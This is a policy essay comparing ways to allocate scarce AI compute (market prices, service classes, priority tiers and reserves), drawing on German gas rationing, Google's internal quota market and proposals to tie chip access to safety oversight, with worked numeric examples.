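Export controls mostly sort buyers by country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes sorting them by whether they accept safety oversight. Only developers that accepted this oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. They would have to notify the government before a run and later submit a risk assessment. Over time, the government could add stricter security, audits of data centers and independent tests before a model's release.

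Belfield would extend the same condition to countries, through a system modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation system. An international agency would certify national rules for frontier AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries without certified rules from importing the most advanced chips.

The threshold that Belfield cites for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ operations in training. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, that takes

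10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about $280 million at $4 an hour. This is more than seven times the total that India had approved for its 237 smaller projects by August. Nearly all enterprises, factories and energy operators would therefore be far below the threshold.

A shortage strengthens the threat of losing access, because a lab refused chips can't easily find others. But the condition would have to cover rented capacity too, or a lab could avoid it by going to a cloud company. It would also have less effect on labs that already have large clusters, unless the government could restrict chips already in use.

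Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute required, or if developers could spread training over many small sites.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) treats allocation more broadly, as a way to influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom. Governments could direct compute to beneficial projects, redistribute it within or between countries, change the overall pace of AI progress, or pool it in a joint project. These methods are feasible because large clusters are easy to detect, chips can be counted and withheld, and few companies make them. It is much harder to keep people from copying data or algorithms.

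Sastry and colleagues present these as options and disagree about which are desirable. They warn that controls could expose private or commercial information, concentrate power, and encourage smuggling or the development of rival supply chains. Small specialized models can also be dangerous without using much compute. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls regularly, and using them only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs.

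In October 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. With a published safety standard, a lab would know what it had to do to keep its access. A general demand for cooperation lets officials decide what a lab must do, and they could use that concentrated power to punish it for a political disagreement.

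Mandatory oversight in return for chips also seems unlikely under the current administration. When the White House announced its accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### How Germany prepared to ration gas

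Germany faced the problem of ranking gas users in 2022, when Russia cut its deliveries. The country's emergency plan has three stages: early warning, alert and emergency. In the emergency stage, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks, could order users to cut consumption. Germany reached the alert stage in June 2022 but didn't go further during that crisis.

The law put protected customers first, meaning households, small businesses, hospitals and other basic social services, and heating plants that served them and couldn't switch fuel. Large industrial users had no such protection.

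The agency decided against a fixed ranking of industries. For large users, it planned to weigh how much gas a cut would save, how quickly the plant could reduce its use, the economic damage, the cost and time of restarting, and the effect on essential supplies. It collected data from about 2,500 of the largest users and built an online platform for this purpose.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agency can save the same amount of gas by closing either of two plants for a day. A glassworks would lose €1 million of output, but its furnace would crack as it cooled and cost €20 million to repair. A paper mill would lose €1.5 million of output and restart the next morning. If the agency ranked the plants by lost output alone, it would close the glassworks and cause €21 million of damage. It should count all the damage and close the paper mill instead, unless the mill makes packaging that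 a drug company can't get elsewhere.

Such dependencies were the hardest part, because a chemical plant might supply hundreds of other companies and the agency couldn't trace them all. Industry groups also had a strong incentive to argue that their members were essential. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, questioned the protection of households, because the rules had been written for short interruptions and a months-long shortage could do lasting damage to industry.

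German industry used roughly 15% less gas in 2022 than in previous years, largely because of high prices and without any orders to shut down. Germany also bought gas from other countries and filled its storage before winter.

Compute differs from gas in ways that make rationing easier in some respects and harder in others.

| | Gas | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What officials can see | How much each site uses, and usually what for | Power use, but not whose jobs are running |
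| Reserves | Months of gas in storage | None, since idle hours are lost |
| Damage from a sudden cut | Can ruin equipment | Small for training with saved progress, large for live services |
| Moving demand elsewhere | Difficult for a factory | Possible if another site has chips and the data may leave |
| Likely length of the shortage | One or two winters | Several years |

Protecting essential users would take a much smaller share of compute than of gas. Households and small businesses used a large share of Germany's gas, so protecting them meant potentially severe cuts for industry. Grid operators and hospitals need only a small share of the world's accelerators, so protecting them would take little from other buyers. But a data center can serve a hospital and an advertising company from the same machines, so an official would have to rely on the cloud company to identify the protected jobs.

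A shortage lasting several years would also give companies time to relabel their work or form partnerships with hospitals to qualify for protection. An agency rationing compute would therefore have to keep checking its list of protected users, whereas Germany's agency had to prepare for one difficult winter.

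## One system for everyone or separate tiers

A list of protected users, like Germany's for gas, creates actor tiers, in which a user's priority depends on who it is. There are at least three other ways to decide who goes first. Sellers could charge everyone the same market price, or let all users choose among service classes. Officials could reserve shares of capacity for a few purposes and leave the rest to the market.

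| Design | Who decides | What they need to know | In a sudden shortage | How a user appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One market price | Buyers, through their bids | Only the bids | The price jumps and low bidders drop out | It can only bid more |
| Service classes | The seller sets the menu and buyers choose | The odds of interruption in each class | The cheapest class stops first | It claims a refund if the seller broke the contract |
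| Actor tiers | Whoever classifies users | Each user's identity and importance | The lowest tier stops first, whatever it is running | It challenges its classification |
| Reserved shares | Officials set the shares, and the market does the rest | The value of each purpose and who serves it | Reserves stay in place and the market absorbs the cut | It challenges a refusal, and can buy in the market meanwhile |

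### Four users under each design

If the price changed every hour, a lab could pause a long training run when chips became too expensive, but it couldn't plan when the model would be ready. Service classes let it buy guaranteed capacity for the main run and cheaper, interruptible capacity for small experiments. Tiers based on the type of organization would give both jobs the same priority, so a minor experiment would go ahead of a hospital's work if labs ranked first, and the main run could be stopped a week before it finished if they ranked last.

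A bank also has both urgent work and work that can wait. Its customers expect an answer in seconds, while a check of last year's transactions can run overnight. The bank knows which jobs are urgent, and service classes give it a reason to separate them from the rest. If a government ranked banks as critical users, all of the bank's work would get priority, including its marketing emails.

A small manufacturer can usually run its simulation overnight in the cheapest class. The long contracts and upfront payments that suppliers want are more often the problem. Neither a single price nor a choice of classes fixes this unless someone sells small amounts of computing by the hour. A reserved share can help if applying for it takes less work than the simulation is worth.

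A grid operator's emergency calculation needs little computing power, but it can't wait, even for an appeal. Someone has to decide before the emergency that the operator qualifies, and test that its access works.

The earlier 100-unit example shows roughly how much is at stake in an emergency. The grid operator wants 2 units worth 50 each, the lab wants 80 worth 10 each, enterprises want 30 worth 8 each and industry wants 20 worth 4 each. Suppose a fault cuts supply to 60 units and the operator still can't bid above the earlier cap of 5. The actor tiers in the table rank the operator first, then industry, enterprises and the lab.

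| Design | Grid operator | Industry | Enterprises | Lab | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One market price | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| Service classes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| Actor tiers | 2 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 500 |
| Market with 2 units reserved for the operator | 2 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 680 |

The cap shuts the operator out under both a single price and service classes. Actor tiers protect the operator, but they also put industry and enterprises ahead of the lab, which loses more value than the operator's calculation is worth. Even if each industrial unit brought the spillover of 6 assumed earlier, the total would be only 620. A reserve of 2 units would bring it to 680, as would lifting the cap. Ranking the lab second would achieve the same total, but officials would have to know how much the lab's work was worth.

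*An Economic Framework for Vaccine Prioritization* (Akbarpour, Budish and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about Covid-19 vaccines. It examines how a government should combine prices with priority for groups it can identify, such as doctors. A group should get free and immediate access if membership reliably signals a large benefit to others or a strong claim on society's help, and if raising revenue matters little. Within other groups, a price works better when the people who would pay most also bring the largest benefits to society. The best plan may therefore combine free access for some groups with prices for others, and let a teacher who pays go ahead of some doctors. A grid operator's emergency calculation seems to qualify for free and immediate access, but "industry" is too broad a group for membership to signal much about social benefit or need.

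### When a reserve pays for itself

Suppose officials reserve 20 of the original 100 units for industry. The open market shrinks to 80 units, so enterprises lose all 18 of theirs and the lab loses 2. Those units were worth 18 × 8 + 2 × 10 = 164. If every recipient brings the assumed spillover of 6, the reserve is worth 20 × 10 = 200, a gain of 36. If only a share s of the reserve goes to such recipients, it is worth

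20 × (4 + 6s).

This equals 164 when s is 70%. At 60%, the reserve is worth 152 and society loses 12.

The earlier reserve of 18 units is slightly safer, because it displaces only enterprises and breaks even at 67%. The last 2 units displace the lab, which values them at 10 each, so reserving them adds no value even in the best case.

The break-even point also depends on supply. If supply fell to 60 units, the whole reserve would come out of the lab's share and displace work worth 200. The reserve would then break even only if every recipient produced the spillover. Officials could shrink the reserve in a shortage, but industry would lose its access just when the market price was highest.

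Officials will sometimes admit users who bring no spillover and turn away others who do. Suppose firms apply for far more than 20 units, and half of that demand would bring the spillover. A check that accepts 90% of the good applications and 20% of the others gives

s = 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%,

and the reserve gains 14. If firms learn what to write on the form and the check starts accepting half of the bad applications, s falls to 64% and the reserve loses 7.

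The damage depends on who receives units by mistake. If 8 of the 20 units go to enterprises posing as manufacturers, those units are still worth 8 each, and the reserve gains 20. If the 8 units go to real manufacturers for routine office work worth 4 a unit, the reserve loses 12. Checking company records would expose the enterprises but not the manufacturers' office work, which does more damage.

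Some claims are easier to check than others. Cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites, but they can't see whether a simulation will make a bridge safer.

### Resale and lobbying

If recipients may resell reserved capacity, many will. An industrial user that values a unit at 4 gains by selling it to an enterprise for 8. If industry got all 20 units free and resold them, capacity would be divided as it was in the original market, and industry would have 160 in cash but no simulations. Resale avoids the loss from a badly aimed reserve, but it removes the spillover that justified the reserve.

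Resale makes more sense when the aim is to help buyers with small budgets. *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim, 2012) compares a market with a lottery that allows resale and one that doesn't. The table applies the paper's model to a case with enough of the good for a quarter of the buyers. Buyers' budgets and the values they place on the good are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the lottery is free.

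| Method | Average value to the final users |
|---|---|
| Market, at a price of 50 | 75 |
| Lottery without resale | 50 |
| Lottery with resale, at a price of about 57 | 78 |
| Best possible division | 87.5 |

The market excludes someone who values the good at 90 but has only 30 to spend. In the lottery, some of these people win the good and keep it. Winners with little use for it can sell it to someone who values it more, but if the rules forbid resale, much of the good stays with people who barely use it. Che and Gale (2006) found in *Market versus Non-Market Assignment of Initial Ownership* that a scheme that favors poorer buyers from the start does better still.

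The prospect of resale also attracts speculators, which leaves less for the buyers the lottery was meant to help. In a simplified version of their model, Che and colleagues found that the best remedy was to tax resale and use the money to pay people with little use for the good to stay out of the lottery. They also suggest that a temporary ban on resale may help, but a ban would work poorly for compute because unused hours are lost. A compute program could instead take back unwanted hours for a partial refund, which would work much like a tax on resale.

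A reserve also gives companies a reason to lobby. When officials set aside 20 free units for industry, the market price rises from 8 to 10. Industry gains 80, but the lab loses its entire surplus of 160, even though it gives up only 2 units. The lab would therefore spend up to 160 to block a policy that benefits society by at most 36. Charging industry nearly 4 per unit would remove most of industry's reason to lobby for the reserve, but the lab would still have reason to oppose it.

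Lobbying can also defeat the purpose of a reserve. Che and colleagues point out that if officials judge merit by how much applicants spend on making their case, the outcome can be the same as in an ordinary market. The money would then go to lobbyists instead of sellers who could build more capacity.

### The case for one system

A single system has fewer boundaries for users to game, and capacity can move quickly to uses that officials have not classified. Litowitz and colleagues raise the possibility of treating access to tokens like access to the telephone network, whose owners had to serve everyone without discrimination. Such a rule could still allow different classes of service, as long as every customer had the same choice.

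Separate pools can also leave chips idle in one while jobs wait in another. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated two computing systems, one quiet and one busy. When each ran only its own users' jobs, the average wait was 128 minutes. When every job could go wherever it was likely to finish first, the wait fell to 4 minutes. Even with two equally busy systems, sharing cut the wait from 134 minutes to 51, because their peaks rarely coincided.

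Systems can share capacity and still give local users some protection. The team also tried a rule that sent jobs to the other system only if it had spare capacity. In the first test, the average wait was 9 minutes, still 93% less than with separate systems. The simulation used artificial jobs, left out the time needed to move data, and didn't directly measure harm to local users. Even so, the results suggest that a reserve is much less wasteful if others can use it when it is free.

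### A market inside Google

Google uses an internal market to divide several hundred thousand accelerators among teams that train models. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026), in *Quota Marketplace*, describe how it works. Executives give each business unit a weight, which fixes its total purchasing power and for which the unit pays in real dollars. Managers within the unit then hand out credits to teams. About once a minute, software places bids for the teams and finds the price at which demand equals supply. In the simplest case, a team gets whichever is smaller:

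chips it wants, or credits it bids ÷ price per chip.

Suppose 100 chips are available. One team bids 600 credits for up to 80 chips, and another bids 400 credits for up to 60. At 10 credits per chip, the first team gets 60 chips and the second gets 40. If Google takes back 50 chips to handle a surge in customer traffic, the price rises to 20 credits and the teams keep 30 and 20 chips, without having to negotiate a new division.

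The team compared this pool with one of similar size that managers divide in advance. Jobs occupied 93% of a popular type of chip in the market pool and 75% in the divided pool. Excluding jobs that had no priority and only used spare chips, the figures were 87% and 42%. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two pools may have had different work. Occupancy also doesn't measure useful work, and the people reporting the results built the system.

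Google lends capacity reserved for traffic surges to the market because it can take the chips back within minutes. The live services that need this capacity don't have to compete for it in the market. Google also lends out new chips that arrive before their intended users can be charged for them. Over one ten-week period, these loans increased the market's supply by at least 25% or so.

Google's design combines tiers, prices and reserves. Executives favor some business units by giving them more weight, a common price moves chips among teams, and live services have first claim on their reserve. The market suits training jobs that can stop and resume. It doesn't guarantee anyone chips. In about 10% of cases, a team wins capacity but still has to compete for chips at the location it needs.

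A team that wants more computing power can ask its managers for extra credits, which is a simple form of appeal. Sivan and colleagues stress that managers can grant these without taking credits from another team. But the number of chips stays the same, so if one team can buy more, others get less.

A market between companies would be harder to run. Google's teams have a common employer that can settle disputes about what matters and forbid sabotage. In an open market with the same rules, a company could push up its rivals' prices without paying anything by submitting an enormous job that was unlikely to fit, because Google's system charges only for the chips a job uses. It would also be unclear who had the authority to decide how much purchasing power a hospital should have compared with Microsoft.

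### The case for tiers

Equal rules can produce very unequal results when a few companies have most of the money. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" between those companies and academic researchers, smaller firms and most of the world's population, who have a tiny fraction of the companies' computing capacity. A separate tier would guarantee these users some capacity, but it would include some who don't need help and exclude others who do.

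Support for small budgets can also vary with the size of the request. According to *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024), when people can also buy privately, the best program may combine a free public option, subsidies that vary with quantity, and ordinary purchases. For compute, a government could offer a few hundred chip-hours free, subsidize part of a medium-sized project, and leave larger projects to the market. Most small manufacturers could then run a test without having to prove their importance to the economy.

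Public duties are a better argument for priority. A grid operator has to prevent blackouts even when doing so is unprofitable. But this duty covers its emergency calculations and not its billing software, so priority should apply to the task rather than the whole company. Dolen and Hawk take this approach by ranking work that makes power grids and supply chains more resilient above ordinary productivity gains. Someone still has to sort the tasks, and most companies can describe some of their work as improving resilience.

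Users have different technical and legal constraints, which are good reasons to sell different products but not to restrict who may buy them. For example, a hospital may need chips located in its own country, but a bank that must also keep its data there needs them just as much.

Tiers also require agreement on what makes a user deserving. People who run, fund or support research computing gave Zachariadis and colleagues several definitions of fairness, including scientific merit, equal access, contribution to costs and national priorities. Labs, banks and factories have even less in common than researchers do, so they would probably find it harder to agree on a ranking.

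### Limiting some uses instead of supplying them

The four designs divide existing capacity without addressing how much there should be. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, argue for limits on growth because data centers use so much energy, water and material and can harm people's health. They note that efficiency gains haven't stopped electricity use from rising. Google reported that it got over six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as five years earlier, yet its data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 than the year before. Cheaper computing encourages companies to add AI to more products.

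Gujral and colleagues would make companies that want to expand prove that doing so reduces the total burden. They also propose capping electricity use and requiring companies to justify new hardware. In a shortage, scientific, climate, accessibility and reliability work could take priority over speculative projects and products designed to maximize engagement.

Electricity use is growing, but that doesn't show that the extra computing does more harm than good. If officials capped supply in the 100-unit example at 80 units, users would lose the same 164 of value as when 20 units went to industry, but nobody would get to use those 20 units. The cap would be worthwhile if running the 20 units caused more than 164 of harm, or 8.2 per unit.

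A cap also doesn't determine which uses should stop. One way to decide is to charge users for the harm they cause. If each unit of computing caused harm worth 9, a charge of 9 would stop the enterprises' work, worth 8, but not the lab's, worth 10. This avoids having to list undesirable uses, but someone still has to estimate the harm, and users with small budgets may need help to pay.

Ranking uses directly would bring back misclassification. A video app designed to keep people watching may also provide captions for deaf users, and a question to a chatbot can be research or a way to pass the time. It would be easier to regulate how products use AI by default. For example, a search engine could generate an AI answer only when the user asks for one. Gujral and colleagues also want companies to disclose how often their products run AI automatically, and to offer slower modes that use less computing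 power.

During a shortage, such changes would free chips for other buyers. They wouldn't reduce total electricity use by themselves, because those buyers would use the chips. People who want to relieve the shortage and people who want to limit the industry could both support a rule on defaults, but only the second group would also need a cap.

### Which rules can be common

Metering can follow the same rules for everyone, using performance tests to compare machines, as the American ACCESS program does. The computing centers that serve the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, use a test called HEPScore, which runs samples of work from real experiments. Its results are reproducible to within 1%, according to Zachariadis and colleagues. AI would need several tests, because a chip that is fast at inference may be slow at engineering simulation.

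Sellers could also follow common rules for disclosing waiting times and interruptions in each service class. A customer who had been refused chips could then see whether others in the same class were getting them.

Safety rules can depend on the work instead of the user. A dangerous training run is just as dangerous at a bank or a government ministry as at a frontier lab. If a favored tier had weaker safety rules, developers would have another reason to try to join it.

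Appeals can follow the same principles on different timetables. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that penalties for asking for too much increase gradually, allow appeals, and spare newcomers who can't yet estimate what they need. A request for a year of free computing can wait for a review, but in an emergency, access should come first and the review afterward, with a penalty for false alarms.

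There are good reasons to vary priority and price by type of work. A bank and a lab can pay the same rate for the same guaranteed service, and a lower rate for work that can wait. In an emergency, a grid operator may need to go ahead of both, even if it can't pay the market price that day. Once the emergency is over, the operator can wait its turn and pay the same rates as everyone else.
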